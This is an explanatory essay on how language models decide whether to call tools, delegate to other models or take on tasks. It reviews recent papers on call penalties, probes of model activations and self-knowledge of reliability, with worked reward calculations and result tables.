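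### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each tool call costs c. If the model is right with probability s on its own and with probability t after calling the tool, it should call when

$$t - c > s$$

This resembles the threshold for declining to answer, with t − c in place of the fixed score for abstaining.

Take a tool that leads to the right answer 99 percent of the time, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time on the easy half of its questions and 30 percent of the time on the hard half. The average scores are:

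| Cost of a call | Always call | Never call | Call only on the hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.625 | 0.895 |
| 0.365 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.788 |
| 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

With a penalty of 0.15 points per call, telling the easy half of the questions from the hard half adds 0.055 points to the best score the model could get without doing so. In this example, the distinction helps only when the penalty is between 0.04 and 0.69, and it helps most at 0.365, where always calling and never calling earn the same score. With no penalty, the model should always call, because the tool is more reliable than the model even on easy questions, and self-knowledge adds nothing to the score. A reward for correct answers alone therefore creates little pressure to call selectively, even if the model has tools.

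The rule also requires the model to know t, which depends on how well it uses the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on word problems with very large numbers. The model called a calculator on 97 percent of the problems and got 2 percent right. When the researchers let it use the calculator on only 20 percent of the problems, it got 14 percent right. A good tool can also make answers less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 150 highly accurate descriptions of people, products and other subjects without searching the web, and 48 of them became less accurate when it had to search. Wu and colleagues found that a model's activations predict whether it needs help better than they predict whether a tool will help.

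### Giving two models the same questions

A model could follow the rule fairly well without any information about itself, for example by using the calculator for numbers above four digits and searching for unfamiliar names. To test whether a model tracks its own reliability, researchers can give two models of different ability the same questions and tools, and see whether their tool calls reflect the difference in ability.

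The most informative questions are those that only one of the models can answer without the tool. Suppose model A can answer 100 questions that B cannot, and B can answer 100 that A cannot. If A tracks its own reliability, it should call the tool more often on the questions that only B can answer, whereas if it responds only to how hard questions look in general, it should call the tool about equally often on both sets.

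Total call rates alone show that many models don't call tools according to need. Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search available. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral Small 3.1 each scored 0.70 out of 1 without searching, and in hindsight each would have done best by searching for 51 percent of the subjects. Qwen searched for 56 percent and Mistral for none. Across all seven models, the best rate in hindsight ranged from 39 to 61 percent, while the actual rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent. No model could reach the hindsight score in practice, because that requires seeing the results with and without search before choosing, but this doesn't explain why models with similar needs searched at such different rates.

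Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured need separately for each model. Four models attempted 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator. The researchers counted a model as needing the calculator on a problem if it failed at least once. They then offered it the calculator and recorded whether it made a call. Their counts give these rates:

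| Model | Needs the calculator | Calls it | Calls it when needed | Calls it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 49% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 18% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 19% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 28% | 25% | 31% |

The model that needed the calculator least called it most often. Three of the four models called it more often when they needed it, so their calls carried some information about their needs, but this pattern could come from how hard the problems looked. The fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, called it slightly less often when it needed help.

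The unnecessary calls are not clearly mistakes, because there was no stated penalty for calling. The definition of need is also strict. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each problem correctly would still fail at least once in ten attempts on 40 percent of the problems. The missed calls are harder to excuse, because Llama 3.2 3B did not call the calculator on three quarters of the problems where it was unreliable.

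*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch on 750 easy tasks that most models can do without tools. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Asking models to use tools sparingly also reduced calls on hard tasks, where each avoided call usually lowered accuracy more than on easy tasks.

The models' activations contain better information about when a tool is needed than their calls reflect. Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from activations whether a model needed the tool, then used it to force or block each call. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches between need and calls fell from 42 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 38 to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. They call this a gap between knowing and doing, but the probe may not have detected self-knowledge. As they point out, hard arithmetic looks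 hard, and probes did less well on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible. A probe could be detecting how hard the problem is, having learned from its training labels the difficulty at which a particular model starts to fail. Testing each model's probe on problems that only one of two models can solve would help separate these explanations.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to call a tool to a direction in the model's activations. The standard instructions that surround a request create a tendency to call, and the content of the request can suppress it. Call rates may therefore vary so much because the instructions affect some models more strongly than others, regardless of the models' abilities.

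### Training models to make fewer calls

Researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary tool calls through both imitation and reinforcement learning. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses imitation. It defines the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model uses a tool even though it can answer without one. On school mathematics, this rate was 66 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 percent for Mistral 7B. The rate partly reflects ability, since a model that always calls a tool has an overuse rate equal to its accuracy without tools.

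They had GPT-4o break about 5,000 questions into steps, with guidance from the source datasets, and label each step as needing a tool or not. They then finetuned five models on the resulting solutions. Across mathematics, current facts and vague user requests, the models made 24 percent fewer calls on average and improved their scores by 37 percent relative to the best baselines. But the labels did not depend on which model was learning from them. On a set of 400 competition mathematics problems, the results were:

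| Model | Correct without tools | Calls per problem, before finetuning | Calls per problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 3.90 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47% | 2.35 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 1.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 3.53 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 72% | 1.55 | 0.79 |

Although the models were very different, they called tools at similar rates after finetuning, which suggests that they mostly learned GPT-4o's choices about which steps need a tool. The weakest model made the fewest calls, which might be sensible if it used tools badly. Before finetuning, it scored lower with tools than without them.

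Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, instead used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the number of calls. For each question, their version of GRPO keeps track of n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one with n calls earns 1. If the model has ever answered correctly without searching, n is 0, and a correct answer after m searches earns

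$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m+4}\right)$$

The reward for a correct answer is multiplied by 0.87 for one search, 0.71 for two and 0.50 for four. If the model's chance of being correct is s without searching and t after one search, a direct answer earns s on average and one search earns 0.87t, so the model should search when 0.87t is greater than s. If every correct attempt has used at least one search, the first search does not reduce the reward. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward because subtracting points for calls had led models to skip searches even when this made their answers wrong.

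They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared them with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers. On TriviaQA, which they left out of training, the results were:

| Training | Searches per question, 3B | Searches per question, 7B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with PPO | 1.58 | 3.35 | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 1.46 | 1.70 | 58.7% | 57.8% |
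| Call penalty with PPO | 1.01 | 1.07 | 55.1% | 62.3% |
| Call penalty with GRPO | 1.05 | 0.43 | 60.8% | 59.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger model searched more than the smaller one, although it should need help less often. With the penalty and GRPO, it searched less than half as often as the smaller one, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The rule predicts this pattern, since knowing one's own reliability increases reward only when calls are penalized. At 0.43 searches per question, the larger model must have answered at least 57 percent of the questions without searching.

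The evidence has limits, though. With PPO, both models settled on about one search per question. On Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, the two GRPO models searched about equally often. Wang and colleagues also changed Search-R1's prompt to instruct the model to search only when necessary, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction in searches.

The two-model comparison is also hard to interpret because the models were trained separately. Each learned from its own successes and failures, so each could have learned a different rule based on how questions are worded. For example, the larger model might skip searches on questions that look like trivia. Different call rates would then show that training had fitted the behavior to the model, but not that the model estimates its own reliability. Researchers could check this by adapting the proposed long-division test.

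Later papers criticize the penalty on other grounds. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy in a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, by 14.2 percent in one case. The paper's own penalty, which depends on difficulty, raised accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition by 6.6 percentage points over a baseline without a penalty, while cutting calls by 44 percent. *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that the target number of calls drifts as the model changes. Some drift is desirable for self-knowledge, because a model that has learned to answer a question alone should stop searching for it. But when the target, n, is the minimum over the whole run, as in the version Wang and colleagues tested, it can only fall, so one lucky guess lowers it permanently.

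*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty can discourage tool calls on questions where the model needs them. In its method, the model attempts each training question with and without tools. The results estimate t and s, the two success rates in the rule, for the current model. As in GRPO, the training program makes the comparison, and the model may or may not learn to make it in advance.

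### Predicting success in agent tasks

An agent given a long task has to decide whether to start and whether to continue. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. A model earned nothing for declining a contract. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. A model would therefore average nothing by accepting or declining every contract, but $0.50 per contract if it knew exactly which tasks it could do. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts but could not reason before deciding.

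All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as it had at first and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had not become better at distinguishing tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't. But declining contracts at random would not have raised its average profit above zero, so it must have made better use of the ability it already had.

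The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, with some aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate estimates, not poor decisions, caused the low profits. This conclusion may not contradict the gap between knowing and doing that Cheng and colleagues report, because the two teams measured different things. Barkan and colleagues used stated confidence, which Kumaran found to reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer. A model's decisions could therefore match its stated confidence while better information in its activations went unused.

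In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on problems they failed. Only four of the ten models distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end than at the start.

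Barkan and colleagues expected that reasoning models would estimate their own success better than other models, but those models did about as well or worse. This is some evidence against the idea that large amounts of reinforcement learning give models accurate knowledge of their abilities. However, the study compared different finished models, and training that rewards correct work usually adds no reward for a good estimate. Some estimates did beat chance, but they may have reflected only how difficult the tasks looked. Researchers could check this by testing whether each model's estimates predict its own successes better than they predict another model's.

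### Delegating to other models and to copies

The same rule applies to handing work to another model, with the helper's success rate as t. The delegating model needs to estimate both the helper's success rate and its own. The models in Ackerman's Delegate Game showed only weak signs of this self-knowledge, but they had not trained on the game. Training can also reward delegation directly.

In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play several roles. One copy receives a factual question and can ask two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search medical abstracts. Each helper can search, answer from memory, or mark its answer as uncertain. The whole group's reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty δ for each search.

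They analyze a simplified game in which each helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and marks the guess as uncertain. Let α be the chance that the helper with the better tool is right after searching, and β the chance that a guess is right. If the game has only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of choices that neither helper can improve by changing its own, this helper searches when

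$$\alpha - \delta > \beta$$

and otherwise both guess. This is the tool-call rule again, and the helpers arrive at it from a shared reward without any labels for when to search.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled several games per question, finetuned the model on good ones, and repeated the process with the updated model. Choosing the game with the highest reward would favor lucky guesses, since a correct guess earns 1 and a correct answer after one search earns 1 − δ. So they first averaged the reward over all games with the same sequence of actions. If guessing was right in only one of eight games, its average reward would be low and the model would train on searching instead. The choice of examples thus depends on the model's own success rate, which GPT-4o's labels in *SMART* did not reflect.

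After training, a copy of the model working alone was better at deciding when to search and when to express uncertainty, including on two question sets left out of training. The result is evidence that a model can learn this from its own outcomes, but it isn't evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because each round finetuned the model to imitate its best attempts. The experiment also used only one base model, so it can't show whether a stronger model would learn to search less.

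Other researchers train an orchestrator, a model that divides up a task and assigns the parts. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) argues for this training by testing models that were only prompted to orchestrate. Qwen3-8B was told to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 very difficult exam questions, and it could call on GPT-5 or three cheaper models. It handed the task to GPT-5 in 73 percent of cases. The paper describes a bias in such orchestrators toward variants of themselves and another toward stronger models regardless of cost. But a small model may be right to use the strongest helper available on very hard questions. Delegating to GPT-5 so often is a mistake only where a cheaper model, or Qwen3-8B itself, would have done nearly as well.

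Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a large-scale example of trained delegation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its orchestrator learned through reinforcement learning when to create sub-agents and can use up to 100 of them. A measure called critical steps penalizes splitting up work without making real progress in parallel.

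If a helper is a copy of the orchestrator, it has the same skills, so delegation helps mainly by saving time or giving the copy a shorter, cleaner context. Suppose a task has four independent parts that take ten minutes each, and the orchestrator gets each part right 95 percent of the time. Working alone, it finishes in 40 minutes and gets all four right 81 percent of the time. With four copies and five minutes of coordination, it finishes in 15 minutes, but if it combines the results correctly 95 percent of the time, its overall success rate falls to 77 percent. To decide whether to delegate, the orchestrator has to know how reliably it can combine results. Whatever it learns about how well its copies do each part also applies to itself.

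*SwarmBench* (2026) measures part of this skill by recording the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much faster the work finishes than if they had run one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speedup was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running many sub-agents is therefore not the same as dividing work well, but neither number measures whether an orchestrator knows which parts it could do reliably itself.

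No published test appears to check whether a trained orchestrator knows its own strengths. Researchers could give two orchestrators of different ability the same tasks and the same fixed set of helpers, with a penalty each time they delegate. An orchestrator that knows its own strengths should keep the parts of a task that it can do and the other orchestrator cannot. Researchers could separately test an orchestrator's knowledge of its helpers by replacing one with a weaker helper and showing the orchestrator a few of the new helper's results.
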